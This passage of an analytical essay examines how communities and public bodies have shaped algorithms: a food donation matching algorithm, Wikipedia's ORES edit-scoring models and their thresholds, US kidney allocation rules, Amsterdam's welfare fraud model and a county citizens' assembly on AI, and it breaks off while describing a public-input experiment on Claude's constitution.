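The comparison also doesn't show that participation produced the improvement, because it is with overworked dispatchers and not with the relevant alternative, an algorithm that analysts design without asking anybody. Picking charities at random gave a Gini index of 32, a more equal distribution than the participants' algorithm produced, so much of the gain in equality may come from no longer relying on dispatchers' memories. Random choice wouldn't have favoured poor areas, but an analyst's algorithm that gave some weight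 to poverty would have.

Lee and colleagues define a legitimate policy as one that people have good reason to support, but their interviews measure perceived legitimacy. All the participants said they trusted the algorithm more and thought it fairer because the organisation cared about fairness and included several groups. Eight came to see 412 Food Rescue more favourably, some because they had learned how hard the decisions were. The participants had volunteered for the study and met the researchers repeatedly over months, and one donor said he thought the algorithm was fair partly because he had come to trust the researchers.

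One volunteer, however, trusted the organisation less after she saw the average model for each group and noticed that the staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair, because everyone had built it together. Showing people how others think can evidently reduce support as well as increase it. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, and learned from the comparison that many didn't.

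### How much of this was deliberation

Very little of the work on the food donation system was public deliberation. Participants spent hours examining their own judgments, and some changed them. One volunteer noticed that she had favoured large charities in some answers and small ones in others, and decided that size shouldn't matter. She reflected carefully, but with a researcher and a computer rather than with other participants. Only five people attended the one workshop, which lasted an hour and covered the voting rule and the groups' weights. Most participants saw the other groups' priorities near the end, after they had built their own models.

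So *WeBuildAI* is mainly a careful way of collecting preferences. Manin would say that it lets people form a will without hearing objections to it. The volunteer who cared about poverty never got to ask the staff why they cared less about it, and the staff might have had a good answer. Lee and colleagues themselves suggest that groups with more polarised opinions might also need public deliberation.

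The method does have an advantage over a jury's written report, because the participants' priorities serve directly as the code and nobody has to translate vague principles into it.

### Wikipedia's edit-scoring service

Volunteers write and moderate Wikipedia, and each language edition sets its own rules. The non-profit Wikimedia Foundation owns the servers but mostly stays out of editorial decisions. Anyone can change an article and the change appears at once, so volunteers called patrollers look for vandalism afterwards. Halfaker and Geiger (2020), in *ORES*, estimate that reading all 290,000 daily edits at ten a minute would take 483 hours a day. If patrollers read only the most suspicious tenth, as picked out by a model, this would fall to about 48 hours.

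A few programmers built the early tools of this kind to remove vandalism fast. The tools did so, but they also undid many clumsy edits by well-meaning beginners and sent those beginners standard warnings. Many beginners left, and the number of editors fell.

ORES, which Halfaker's team at the Foundation launched in 2015, divided up work that the same engineers had usually done. Volunteers could ask for a model, say what it should predict and label the examples. The team trained the model and ran it on the Foundation's servers. Anyone could then, without permission, request a score for any edit and build a tool that used it. The code, training data and discussions were public. By 2020, ORES had 110 models covering 44 languages.

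Labelling edits involved a decision about values. When the team asked patrollers which edits were damaging, they distinguished people who meant harm from people who were trying to help but had broken a rule, and they wanted to treat the two groups differently. The labelling form therefore asked about damage and good faith separately, and the team trained a model for each. Patrollers could then look for vandals, or for beginners who needed advice. An engineer who had treated every past removal as an example of damage would have missed this distinction.

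Tool builders also chose their own thresholds. On English Wikipedia, a threshold of about 0.3 caught 75% of damaging edits and spared patrollers from reading 88% of all edits. Only 21.5% of the flagged edits were damaging. So out of 1,000 edits, a patroller would check 120, find 26 damaging ones and miss about 9 others. The other 94 flagged edits would be good ones that took a moment to read. A bot that undid every edit above the same threshold would remove those 94 good edits. No single threshold suits both uses, which is a good argument for leaving the choice to whoever knows how people will use the score.

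### Communities that corrected and stopped models

On Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer set up a page where patrollers could list good edits that ORES had scored as damaging. Within hours they were sorting the mistakes by type. One type involved the word "ha", which means "has" in Italian but which the model treated as laughter, a common sign of vandalism in English. The team removed it from the list of suspicious words. Basque editors asked for a change to a model that rated articles, because it gave too much weight to category links. Removing the links from the model made it slightly less accurate on the test data, but editors said its ratings now fitted their idea of quality better, so their judgment in effect overrode the accuracy score.

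Spanish Wikipedia had a more serious problem with PatruBOT, a volunteer's bot that automatically undid any edit scoring above a threshold. The volunteer had set the threshold far too low. Puzzled editors complained to the ORES team, who had never heard of the bot. According to Halfaker and Geiger, Spanish editors collected examples of its mistakes on a public page, agreed that it should stop, and had an administrator block its account. Another bot later took over the job with a higher threshold.

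Smith, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Keeping Community in the Loop*, give a less favorable account. In their account, the bot ran for weeks while the community was unable to turn it off, and at its settings about three in four of the edits it undid were fine. The difference is odd because Halfaker is an author of both papers. Either way, many people lost good edits before anyone stopped the bot. Editors at first blamed the wrong people, which shows that public code and a block button help only once someone identifies the program responsible.

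Dutch Wikipedia almost rejected a model that would rate articles. Two editors, Ciell and RonnieV, wanted the model, and Ciell raised the idea on the community's main discussion page. The first responses were very negative. Editors doubted that an algorithm could measure quality, and they didn't want a model built around English Wikipedia's standards. Some changed their minds when they heard that the model would learn from Dutch ratings on a Dutch scale. Halfaker and Geiger write that the tone changed completely when editors learned that only people who switched the scores on would see them, and that the community would manage the add-on itself. The community then approved a trial.

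That discussion comes closer to deliberation than anything in the Pittsburgh project. People gave reasons against a proposal, heard replies and changed their minds. The discussion also affected the outcome, since the community could have rejected the proposal.

The Foundation's team kept more control than these cases suggest. No model went live without the team's approval, and Halfaker and Geiger admit that it acted as a stronger gatekeeper than they had planned. The team had at most three paid staff and three volunteers, and no written policy on which requests to refuse. It turned down several requests for a plagiarism detector because building one was too hard technically. Editors had to rely on the team's goodwill for every step before a model produced scores.

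### Whose values, and which threshold

Halfaker chose to exclude editors' past warnings, which he called "rap sheets", from the data ORES used. He told Smith and colleagues that this almost doubled the number of edits patrollers had to review. He still thought it was right, because edits should be scored without regard to the editor's reputation. Many people would agree with him, but an engineer had made this trade-off for everyone.

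Smith and colleagues interviewed 16 people who built, used or studied ORES, including Halfaker, to find out what they wanted from it. Five values came up across all the groups:

1. The system should reduce the work of maintaining Wikipedia.
2. People should keep the final say.
3. It should suit the different ways in which people work.
4. It should encourage newcomers and other under-represented editors.
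5. It should help people and algorithms to earn the community's trust.

Editors who commented on a draft of the study agreed with the list of values. Agreeing on a list is easy, though, because the values only conflict once someone sets a threshold. For example, removing bad edits within seconds saves work but discourages beginners who made an honest mistake. One developer suggested leaving well-meant errors up for an hour or even a day, since a formatting mistake does little harm. The study also had trouble recruiting newcomers, the group a harsh threshold would hurt most.

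Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The Model Card Authoring Toolkit*, tried to get editors to discuss the threshold itself. Ciell and RonnieV, who had asked for the Dutch model, were among the authors. The researchers held four online workshops of two to three hours, with nine Dutch and six English Wikipedians in all. Each person moved a slider to choose a threshold, saw how many errors of each kind it caused for newcomers, anonymous editors and experienced editors, and wrote down their reasons. The group then compared everyone's choices in a table, discussed them and wrote a joint proposal, which could include up to three models if they couldn't agree on one.

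People argued from their own experience. One experienced editor wanted few false alarms because they reviewed edits only occasionally and disliked interruptions. Another wanted to see as many suspicious edits as possible and judge them herself, but suggested fewer false alarms for new moderators, who could easily feel overwhelmed. A Dutch editor who had put accuracy first changed her mind after hearing that administrators didn't want that model. One participant proposed a traffic light with an orange setting between two people's thresholds.

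The 14 people who filled in surveys before and after rated their own understanding of ORES at 5.4 out of 10 on average beforehand and 7.6 afterward. Average trust rose from 6.5 to 7.4. The number who gave top importance to overall accuracy fell from nine to five. This looks like an improvement, because damaging edits are as rare as frauds in the invented welfare office, and a system can miss most rare cases and still have high overall accuracy.

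There was no comparison group, and participants knew what the researchers hoped for. People can also feel that they understand a trade-off when they don't. The paper twice describes reducing false positives as catching all the damaging edits, which is what reducing false *negatives* does. Even specialists can confuse these terms, so organisers should probably say "good edits removed" and "bad edits missed" instead.

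The workshops are still the clearest example here of deliberation about a cut-off, and they show that ordinary users can discuss one sensibly in an afternoon. The wider community might not accept the result, though, because the 15 volunteers had no mandate from the thousands of other editors, and administrators normally choose the cut-offs.

### After ORES

The Wikimedia Foundation has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, a model-hosting service run by the Foundation's machine learning team. Tool builders can still request scores and choose their own thresholds. Each language community decides whether to switch on Automoderator, a Foundation tool that undoes edits with high scores, and how cautious to make it.

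Volunteers are less involved in making some of the newer models. One predicts whether other editors will undo an edit, and it learns from past removals. It can therefore cover dozens of languages without volunteers having to label thousands of examples in each, which small communities may welcome. But Halfaker and Geiger had warned against treating past removals as a reliable record of which edits are bad, and patrollers have often been too hard on beginners. The communities still control the thresholds, but the Foundation now has more say over what the score means.

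In June 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation announced a short trial that would let some readers choose to see AI-written summaries at the top of Wikipedia articles. Many editors on English Wikipedia objected because they felt the decision had bypassed them. They also feared errors and damage to Wikipedia's reputation, and many saw no reason to put machine-written text above introductions that volunteers had written together. The Foundation paused the trial and said it wouldn't introduce summaries without involving editors.

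Like the Dutch scores, the summaries were optional. But the Dutch community would have run its own add-on, whereas the Foundation had designed the summaries and would have shown them to the public under Wikipedia's name. The protest was also limited as a form of public control, because the summaries were for readers, who vastly outnumber editors, and hardly any readers took part in the discussion that stopped them. Nobody asked readers what they thought, though perhaps most would have sided with the editors.

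### Why people accepted some of these systems

People may accept a system for at least four reasons: they can see how it works, they influenced its design, they can change or stop it later, or they already belong to a community they trust.

| | Could people see how it worked? | Did they influence the design? | Could they change or stop it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food donation algorithm | Yes | Yes | Only slightly | Participants trusted it |
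| PatruBOT | Partly | Most did not | Yes, eventually | Editors had it blocked |
| Dutch scores, at first | Partly | Unclear to them | Unclear to them | Very negative |
| Dutch scores, once explained | Yes | Yes | Yes | Editors approved a trial |
| Article summaries | Partly | Hardly | Yes, by protesting | The Foundation paused the trial |

Membership can't explain the differences, because everyone in the table already belonged to the community concerned. Wikipedia's editors accepted some systems and rejected others, so belonging isn't enough to make people accept a system, though it might still be necessary. Most benefit claimants are strangers to the organisation they deal with, but nobody in these cases was, and people who dislike a charity or a website tend not to volunteer for it.

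Visibility isn't enough to make users accept a system either. Editors could inspect PatruBOT's code, but inspecting it didn't make them like the bot. The code and data for earlier Wikipedia models had also been published, but few people built alternatives until ORES provided servers, engineers and a way to ask for changes. Visibility can have some effect by itself, since in Fulay's experiment showing people others' experiences raised trust without giving anyone influence. That effect can't be measured from these cases, because the systems that users accepted all offered more than visibility.

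Influence and the power to revise are harder to tell apart. The Pittsburgh participants had a lot of influence but little power to revise, and they were satisfied, which suggests that people don't always insist on being able to turn a system off. But they were a small, friendly group, and a human dispatcher could still overrule the algorithm. The Dutch discussion is the best evidence that the power to revise matters, because the same people changed their attitude to the same proposal within one conversation, and the largest change came after they heard that they would stay in control. They had just heard that the model would use their own standards, though, so both reasons may have contributed. The account also comes from the team that wanted the project to go ahead.

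An experiment could separate the effect of helping to design a model from the effect of being able to switch it off. The Wikimedia Foundation could offer a new model to 40 small language editions, let a random half help design it, and give an independently chosen random half the power to switch it off. If editions with only the off switch were as willing to adopt the model as editions that had also helped design it, influence on the design would matter little for buy-in.

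### When shared control gives people good reason

Shared stewardship means users or affected people keep joint control of a system after its launch, including the power to inspect, revise or withdraw it. Wikipedia's editors had part of this control. They could inspect almost everything, correct models with the team's help, and withdraw the tools built on them, but the Wikimedia Foundation controlled the servers and made the final decision on new models.

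This arrangement partly answers Schuster and Kilov's objection that voters can't foresee what a model will learn from their principles. Spanish editors didn't have to foresee PatruBOT's mistakes, because they could find them, argue about them publicly and get the bot blocked. Someone who loses an argument about a threshold also has more reason to accept the result if she can reopen the question when errors accumulate.

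That reason is stronger for established editors than for beginners. A newcomer whose first edit disappears may join the discussion, but she has to know that a bot removed it, find the right page and argue with people who have been there for years. About 16% of English Wikipedia's editors are women, according to Shen and colleagues, and Dutch editors are mostly highly educated men over 40. Such a community can govern itself carefully and still neglect the people its filters discourage.

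The mistakes on Wikipedia are also easy to repair, since an editor can restore a deleted paragraph in seconds. The welfare office can't undo the harm to a claimant who goes without food for a week. If the office wanted to share control of its model, it would have to publish the number of honest people it investigates every month and pay a standing panel that included recent claimants to read the figures. It couldn't wait for claimants to notice a pattern of errors and organise themselves. The panel would also need the power to suspend the model while the office still disputed that anything was wrong.

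## Public bodies that consulted on algorithms: kidneys, welfare fraud and county AI policy

Someone with failing kidneys or no income has to deal with whatever system the government runs, whereas editing Wikipedia or volunteering for a food charity is optional. The United States spent ten years arguing about the formula that decides who gets a donated kidney. Amsterdam heard benefit recipients' objections to a model for detecting welfare fraud and tried it anyway. In 2026 Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked residents chosen by lottery how its staff should use AI.

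### A rule to save the most years of life

About 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney. Most people who donate after death don't choose a recipient, so a computer ranks the patients who could use each kidney. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the ranking rules under federal law, develops them through committees and asks the public for comments. David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* is about how the kidney rule changed between 2004 and 2014. Robinson summarised it in a talk, which Hendrix (2023) transcribed under the same title.

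The old rule wasted years of life because it could give a young donor's kidney to someone with few years to live, or an elderly donor's kidney to a young patient who would later need another (Stanford HAI, *Evolution of an Algorithm*, 2020). The first proposal for replacing it used life years from transplant (LYFT), which is how long a patient would probably live with the kidney minus how long they would live on dialysis. A 25-year-old who would live 35 years with a kidney and 15 on dialysis would gain 20 years. A 55-year-old who would live 15 years with it and 8 on dialysis would gain 7, so the kidney would go to the 25-year-old.

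In February 2007, hundreds of people met at a Dallas airport hotel to discuss the idea. They included surgeons, nurses, social workers, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors. An outside group of analysts had worked out who would gain and lose, and showed the results in charts. People in their twenties would get 23% of the kidneys instead of 7%, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

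The lunchtime speaker was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited disease that slowly destroys the kidneys. He had looked after himself for decades and was only now close to needing dialysis. He argued that the plan would punish him for not having needed a kidney sooner.

Everyone is young once, so a rule like LYFT that favours the young would at some point favour anyone who lived under it from birth and might fall ill at any age. That doesn't do much to justify LYFT to Grawe, who had been young under the old rule and would be old under the new one. LYFT would also have favoured patients who were healthier to begin with, and Robinson points out that these patients tended to be wealthier and whiter.

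| Proposal | Who would get the kidneys | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LYFT | Mainly the patients who would gain the most years | OPTN dropped it, partly because patients and others called it unfair to older people |
| "20/80" | The best fifth would go to the patients with the longest to live, and the rest to patients within 15 years of the donor's age | The federal government argued that it broke the Age Discrimination Act |
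| 2014 rule | The best fifth go first to the patients likely to live longest, and waiting time matters most for the rest | OPTN adopted it |

The 2014 rule still uses age to estimate how long a patient will live, but it also uses diabetes, years on dialysis and any earlier transplant. Robinson calls it a messy compromise. It increased the total benefit from transplants without greatly changing each age group's chances.

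The participants gradually changed each other's minds about what would be fair, as one would expect from Manin's argument about deliberation. Robinson had begun the research with a different view, thinking of public opinion as a raw material that officials could collect. Robinson thinks the debate worked because somebody paid for plain-language summaries, charts and yearly audits, and that releasing the data alone would not have been enough. The organisers did less to help people attend. Patients had to find the time and get themselves to meetings, which is hard for anyone who is ill or short of money.

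### What improved, and why a formula is an easier case

The 2014 rule also changed how the network counts waiting time. Suppose two patients start dialysis on the same day, but one's doctor puts her on the transplant list immediately and the other's takes three years to do so. The first patient would have stayed three years ahead under the old rule, but the new rule counts both patients' waiting time from the start of dialysis. White patients tended to join the list earlier because doctors followed their health more closely.

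After 2014, transplant rates for listed patients of different races moved closer together. This is good evidence that the new rule reduced racial inequality, since the new way of counting waiting time was expected to have that effect. It isn't conclusive, because other things changed too and there was no comparison group. It also isn't evidence that deliberation caused the improvement. The main argument for ten years was about whether to maximise benefit or give everyone an equal chance, and a committee of experts might have corrected the waiting times without public deliberation.

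The kidney rule is a formula that people wrote, not a model trained on past decisions about who should get a kidney, which makes it an easier case for deliberation than a fraud model or a chatbot. If a committee gives waiting time more weight, the ranking changes exactly as the committee specified, so Schuster and Kilov's worry about what a model will learn from agreed principles hardly arises. But the participants in Dallas were arguing about what the rule should aim for, as people would have to do for any model. Grawe would have made the same objection to a learned model that predicted life years perfectly.

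The formula also depends on two scores that use past data to predict how long a kidney will last and how long a patient will live. At a meeting recorded in OPTN (2025), the chair of the kidney committee called both scores somewhat crude. One member complained that the kidney score ignores how well a donor's diabetes was managed. The network has removed race from the kidney score, so even a technical input can reflect a choice that people later reject.

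### A map that almost nobody discussed

Robinson found that the debates hardly mentioned geography, although it mattered a great deal. The country was divided into territories, and a kidney usually went to someone in the territory where the donor had died. According to Stanford HAI, waiting times in one territory could be 20 times as long as in another. Wealthy patients could join several lists and fly to wherever an organ became available first. The debates also neglected how patients get onto the list. Hospitals are sometimes reluctant to list people who might struggle to get care after a transplant.

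In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the territories, under which a lung available just across the state line in New Jersey would go to a patient there, even one who was less ill. The network then replaced the territories for lungs with a circle around each donor's hospital, and later did the same for kidneys. Robinson contrasts the decade of public debate with the few days a court took to settle other important questions.

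The Health Resources and Services Administration, the federal agency that oversees the network, sent a letter ordering a halt to the new kidney circles policy while it reviewed a critical comment submitted 12 days earlier (HRSA, 2020). The circles took effect in 2021.

The 2014 rule's balance between age and benefit, which people had argued about for a decade, survived the lawsuit. The borders changed, but almost nobody had deliberated about those. The participants' agreement gave Holman no reason to accept a border they had never discussed, so the lawsuit corrected an omission more than it overrode a public decision. The episode shows that a deliberation has authority only over the questions on its agenda, and that people it left out may be able to go to court.

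Court-driven change also leaves some people worse off. In comments on HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (2025), the association of organisations that collect organs said that sharing over longer distances seemed to have made the system fairer but had led to the loss of transplantable kidneys.

### Asking people to weigh one value against another

Because the circles have fixed edges, someone 251 nautical miles from a donor's hospital can still lose a kidney to someone 249 miles away, even if the two patients are otherwise nearly identical. The network therefore planned to replace its categories with a single score, a system called continuous distribution. For kidneys, the score would combine ten attributes, including medical urgency, waiting time, expected survival and distance. The patient's rating on each attribute would be multiplied by that attribute's weight, so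 a rating of 0.5 on an attribute with a weight of 20 would add 10 points to the total. The donor's characteristics can change how much some attributes count.

Larkin (2022), in *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, describes how the network asked for opinions on how to choose the weights. Participants compared eight considerations in 28 pairs, rating how much more important one was than the other on a scale from 1 (equal) to 9 (extremely important).

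A simpler version with three considerations shows how such answers become weights. Suppose someone thinks urgency is 3 times as important as waiting time and 9 times as important as distance, and that waiting time is twice as important as distance. These answers are not quite consistent, since the first and last imply that urgency is 6 times as important as distance, not 9. A common solution is to put the ratios in a table and take the geometric mean of each row.

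| | Compared with urgency | Compared with waiting | Compared with distance | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3.00 | 70% |
| Waiting | 1/3 | 1 | 2 | 0.87 | 21% |
| Distance | 1/9 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.38 | 9% |

The method is useful because most people would struggle to say directly that urgency deserves 70% of the points. But it hides the contradiction in this person's answers, which a discussion might have brought out.

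In the real exercise, a patient who could no longer have dialysis ranked first and a patient who lived near the donor's hospital ranked last. But only 431 people took part, and 65% of them were professionals at transplant hospitals. Patients made up 10%, and the general public and others made up 1%, or about four people. Larkin warns that the results are not a public opinion survey. The report also includes a version that weights six groups equally. This stops hospital staff from dominating, but it gives the four or so people in the general public and others group as much influence as about 280 professionals.

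Participants in the exercise gave their preferences and comments but did not discuss them with each other. One participant raised the serious objection that hospitals could game a system that gave priority to urgent cases. If that is correct, people who ranked urgency first might have wanted to change their answers, but they had no chance to reply. The deliberation took place in the kidney committee, which was to consider the results alongside its own priorities and the law.

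In September 2023 the network's board told the committee to focus on donated kidneys that go unused and on placing kidneys more efficiently. Participants in the exercise had ranked "placement efficiency" last, but the question had described it only as living near the donor's hospital. They might have answered differently if asked about kidneys going to waste.

The committee could at least test far more options than the people in Dallas could. *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* describes software that simulates a year of kidney allocation in about 15 seconds instead of more than six hours. Simulating 50,000 policies on one computer would have taken about 34 years at the old speed, but would take about nine days at the new one. The committee's partners at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had simulated 50,000 policies by June 2025 and found many that might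 reduce waste. Members could therefore start from the results they wanted, such as keeping high priority for people who had once donated a kidney, and look for weights that would produce them. Asking ordinary people which results they want is better than asking them whether urgency is 3 or 4 times as important as waiting, but the interactive website was for committee members.

One person commented in 2025 that the new system closely resembled LYFT, which the community had already rejected. Expected survival is one of the ten attributes, so the resemblance depends on how much weight it gets. If the weight were high enough, a technical setting would give patients what they had turned down in an open debate. To let people check, the network would need to publish the expected share of kidneys for each age group again, as the analysts did in Dallas.

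### The pause

Organisations that collect kidneys sometimes skip down the ranked list to a hospital that they expect to accept a kidney quickly, because they fear it will otherwise go to waste. When they do, the weights used in the ranking don't affect where the kidney goes, however carefully people chose them. *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?* (Yu, 2026) reports that these organisations placed 4,595 kidneys out of sequence in 2024, at least ten times as many as in 2020. The median position at which they left the list also moved from 393 to 28, which makes it harder to believe that skipping is always a last resort.

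At the committee's June 2025 meeting, an HRSA representative said that judgments about kidney quality needed experts, patients and families, and that HRSA would not make them. The next month, HRSA's *Modernization in Action* (2025) announced a pause on all new work on continuous distribution until the network had dealt with the skipping. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, says the main reason was limited money and acknowledges the years of work volunteers had already done. HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) confirms the pause, and HRSA's updates for June, July and August 2026 don't report a restart for kidneys.

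HRSA kept its word in a narrow sense, because it didn't choose the weights itself, but it did decide whether anyone else could. That decision is defensible because a new ranking would achieve little if organisations ignored it, and HRSA answers to an elected government. But it leaves waiting patients worse off. A few months earlier, one of them had begged the network to start using the new system and suggested designing it to prevent the skipping.

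Lungs have had continuous distribution since 2023, and skipping increased there too. In its *June 2026 update* (2026), HRSA invited comments on revisions meant to reduce it. Patient groups had earlier complained in a letter published by the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) that somebody appeared to have overridden the lung committee's unanimous recommendations, and asked for an explanation. According to its *July 2026 update* (2026), HRSA also plans to make some of the network's most important policies directly enforceable by the health secretary. That would help ensure that rules reached through deliberation are followed, but it would also give more power to the people who can already stop the deliberation.

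### Amsterdam asks, and goes ahead

Amsterdam wanted its Smart Check model to select welfare applications for investigation without treating any group unfairly. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city assessed the model's effects on privacy and human rights. The Pulitzer Center reports that the newsrooms Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and Trouw obtained several versions of the model and data on its results for real applicants. They published their findings in June 2025.

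The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare* reports that Smart Check used 15 characteristics of each application and a method called an explainable boosting machine. This kind of model gives each characteristic its own contribution to the score and adds up the contributions, much as continuous distribution adds up points for kidneys. Amsterdam's officials could read the contributions but hadn't chosen them. Smart Check learned them from past cases, whereas people choose the points for kidneys.

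A council of benefit recipients objected to using a model for this purpose at all, rather than to how the city had set it up. The city decided to pilot the model anyway. If the scores were true probabilities, the pilot's cut-off of 0.56 would imply that a needless investigation is about 1.3 times as bad as missing a warranted one (0.56 / 0.44). Recipients might have argued for a higher cut-off, but no cut-off would have addressed their objection to using a model.

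Before the pilot, tests showed that the model wrongly singled out migrants and men. The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data, which means counting some past cases more heavily than others. Suppose staff had marked 120 of the 400 migrants in the data as suspicious (30%), and 90 of the 600 Dutch nationals (15%). In a common version of the method, each migrant marked as suspicious counts as 0.7 of a case and each Dutch national marked as suspicious counts as 1.4, with smaller adjustments to everyone else. Both groups then have a rate of 21%, so the model no longer learns that migrants are more suspicious.

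This can overcorrect. If staff had been too hard on migrants and the true rates were 20% and 15%, equal rates in the data would make Dutch nationals look riskier than they were. In Amsterdam's live pilot, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly singled out Dutch nationals and women. Overcorrection may explain this, but so might other factors, such as a change in who applied. Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the remaining bias led the city to scrap the system. The register lists September 2023 as the system's end date.

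The recipients got the outcome they had asked for, but because of the city's own test results. It is reassuring that Amsterdam measured the harm and then stopped, which many public bodies don't do. But a pilot on live applications exposes real applicants to the risk of a wrongful investigation, and following the recipients' advice would have avoided that. Nobody knew beforehand that the correction would fail, and that uncertainty is a reason to count an objection from the people who will bear the harm as evidence, even when they can't prove their point.

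The case also shows a limit of deliberation. Even if the recipients had helped design Smart Check and approved every input, the bias might still have reversed. People can agree that a model should treat men and women alike, but they have to measure its results to know whether it does.

### Twenty-nine residents and an 80% threshold

The Snohomish County council supported a citizens' assembly on AI in response to reports that local officials had used ChatGPT to answer emails and draft policy. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) gives the fullest account. Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, which facilitated the assembly, knew of no earlier one on AI. The organisers posted 15,000 letters and, to reach people without a permanent address, delivered about 250 more through social services and care providers. Members received $500 each, and the organisers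 provided childcare.

Sources disagree about how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* says 40 residents began work in May 2026, and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40, but KNKX counted 29. The voting supports the lower figure, at least for the final day. One recommendation failed with 79% of the vote, which matches 23 votes out of 29 but no whole number of votes out of 40. If 11 people did drop out, the group that voted may have been less representative than the one chosen by lottery.

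Members met over three weekends. They questioned academics, company executives and a former prime minister of Norway, and acted out scenes such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an obtuse AI phone system. They wrote proposals on the walls and commented on each other's with sticky notes. Some changed their minds. A software engineer who used AI every day began to give more weight to its social effects, and Hillary Moralez, who had hoped to stop the county from using AI, came to see how it could help with translation.

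One group proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, and others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Either limit could mislead, as overall accuracy does, because the invented welfare office could investigate nobody, miss every fraud and still meet it. The members would have needed separate limits for the two kinds of error. County staff or an analyst could have pointed this out, but the county executive kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence. Several members wanted to hear from the staff, as did Nate Nehring, a councilmember who sponsored the project.

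A recommendation needed 80% support to pass, so if all 29 members voted, any six could block it. Thirty-five passed, including proposals that humans should always make final decisions, that staff should disclose when AI has helped to answer an email, and that a board of experts, residents and employees should monitor the county's systems. A recommendation that the county should use AI to help employees rather than replace whole departments or types of job got 79% and failed by one vote. The final report also listed several dozen proposals that won a majority but less than 80%.

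A high threshold protects minorities from recommendations they dislike, but not from what the county is already doing. If 23 of 29 members want a safeguard and six don't, there is no recommendation, and the county may go on as before. The threshold therefore favours the existing policy, which in this case was a fairly long list of AI tools.

According to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, the council had agreed in advance to receive the recommendations and respond to them. It received them on 8 July 2026. Councilmembers had said they would take the recommendations seriously and consider making them law, although one also expected that some would probably be "crazy and unimplementable". There is no sign yet that the county has adopted any of them. New America's announcement of a discussion on 2 November with the two councilmembers who sponsored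 the assembly mentions no law or policy based on the recommendations.

### Whether people could say no

| | Could participants say no? | Who had the last word? | Did the losing side accept it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney rule of 2014 | To a proposal, but not to having a rule | The network, within limits set by the federal government and the courts | The compromise on age has lasted, but patients had no alternative |
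| Continuous distribution | They could object in comments | HRSA, which paused it | Some patients want it to go ahead |
| Smart Check | Yes, but the city could overrule them | The city | The recipients objected, and later got the outcome they wanted |
| Snohomish assembly | To some uses of AI, but not to AI altogether | The county council | Too early to tell |

Nobody appears to have measured losers' consent in any of these cases. The 2014 compromise has lasted, but this is weak evidence of acceptance because patients who think it unfair can't join another list with different rules. The lung lawsuit shows that people may put up with a rule until somebody has the means to challenge it. In Snohomish County, the real test of consent will come if the council adopts only the easy recommendations, since partial adoption slightly lowered people's ratings in the Belgian experiment.

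Participants in the kidney debate could reject a particular proposal but not every rule, because each kidney has to go to somebody. While the debate continued, the old way of counting waiting time stayed in force, and it disadvantaged Black patients until 2014. Rejecting a new system usually means keeping the old one, and the people harmed by the old one may not be those who rejected its replacement.

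Fraud models and office chatbots are different, because a government can manage without them. If a consultation doesn't let people reject such a system, their other answers can be mistaken for support. Suppose 13 of the welfare office's 24 jurors want no model, 7 want a cut-off of 0.7 and 4 want a cut-off of 0.4. If the office lets them choose only between the cut-offs, the 13 will probably vote for 0.7 as the less harmful option. The office can then report that 20 of 24 jurors, or 83%, supported its model with a cut-off of 0.7, although 13 of those 20 wanted no model.

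The Snohomish members faced a milder version of this. When they saw the list of AI tools the county already used, one asked why they were there. Moralez told KNKX that stopping everything was "completely not an option". Jessica Rhodes, who opposed AI largely because of its environmental effects, said the facilitators kept steering people away from the subject. She and a few others wrote their own recommendations in their spare time, and the organisers eventually agreed to add them as an appendix. Youngblood defended the facilitators' approach by saying that the assembly had to concentrate on what the county controls. That is a reasonable ground for leaving out some questions about data centres, but not for leaving out whether the county should use AI, which it does control.

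Amsterdam's welfare recipients could say no to the model, but their answer wasn't final, and there are decent arguments for denying them a veto. They represented the people the model might flag for investigation, while the city also had to consider taxpayers and anyone whom human investigators already treated unfairly. An elected government can claim to act for all these groups. If every affected group had a veto, very little would change, including the things that are wrong now.

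A city that overrules the people most exposed to a model owes them more than a chance to speak. It could publish a reply to their objection and state, before the pilot starts, what results would end it. Amsterdam, for example, could have promised to end its pilot if the rate of wrongful flags for any group exceeded the average by more than an agreed amount, and let the recipients' council help set that amount. The recipients would still have failed to prevent the trial, but they would have had some control over when it ended. The oversight board that the Snohomish assembly proposed could enforce a similar condition there if the county council gives it the power to switch a system off.

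## Public input into the rules of language models

The Snohomish assembly could advise county staff on when to use a chatbot, but it had no say over what the chatbot refuses to do or how it answers political questions. The companies that build chatbots make those decisions. Since 2023, some of them have asked members of the public for help, mostly by collecting opinions online, and in one case researchers trained a model on the result.

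### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic already trained Claude on a written list of principles when it joined the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to test what would happen if the public supplied the list. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe the experiment, which went as follows:

1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who resembled the population in age, gender, income and region.
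2. Participants used Polis, a website on which people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start with.
3. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything that a constitution couldn't affect. Participants had submitted 1,127 statements, and 275 were left.
4. They ranked these by how widely people in different camps agreed with them, and kept enough to supply 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
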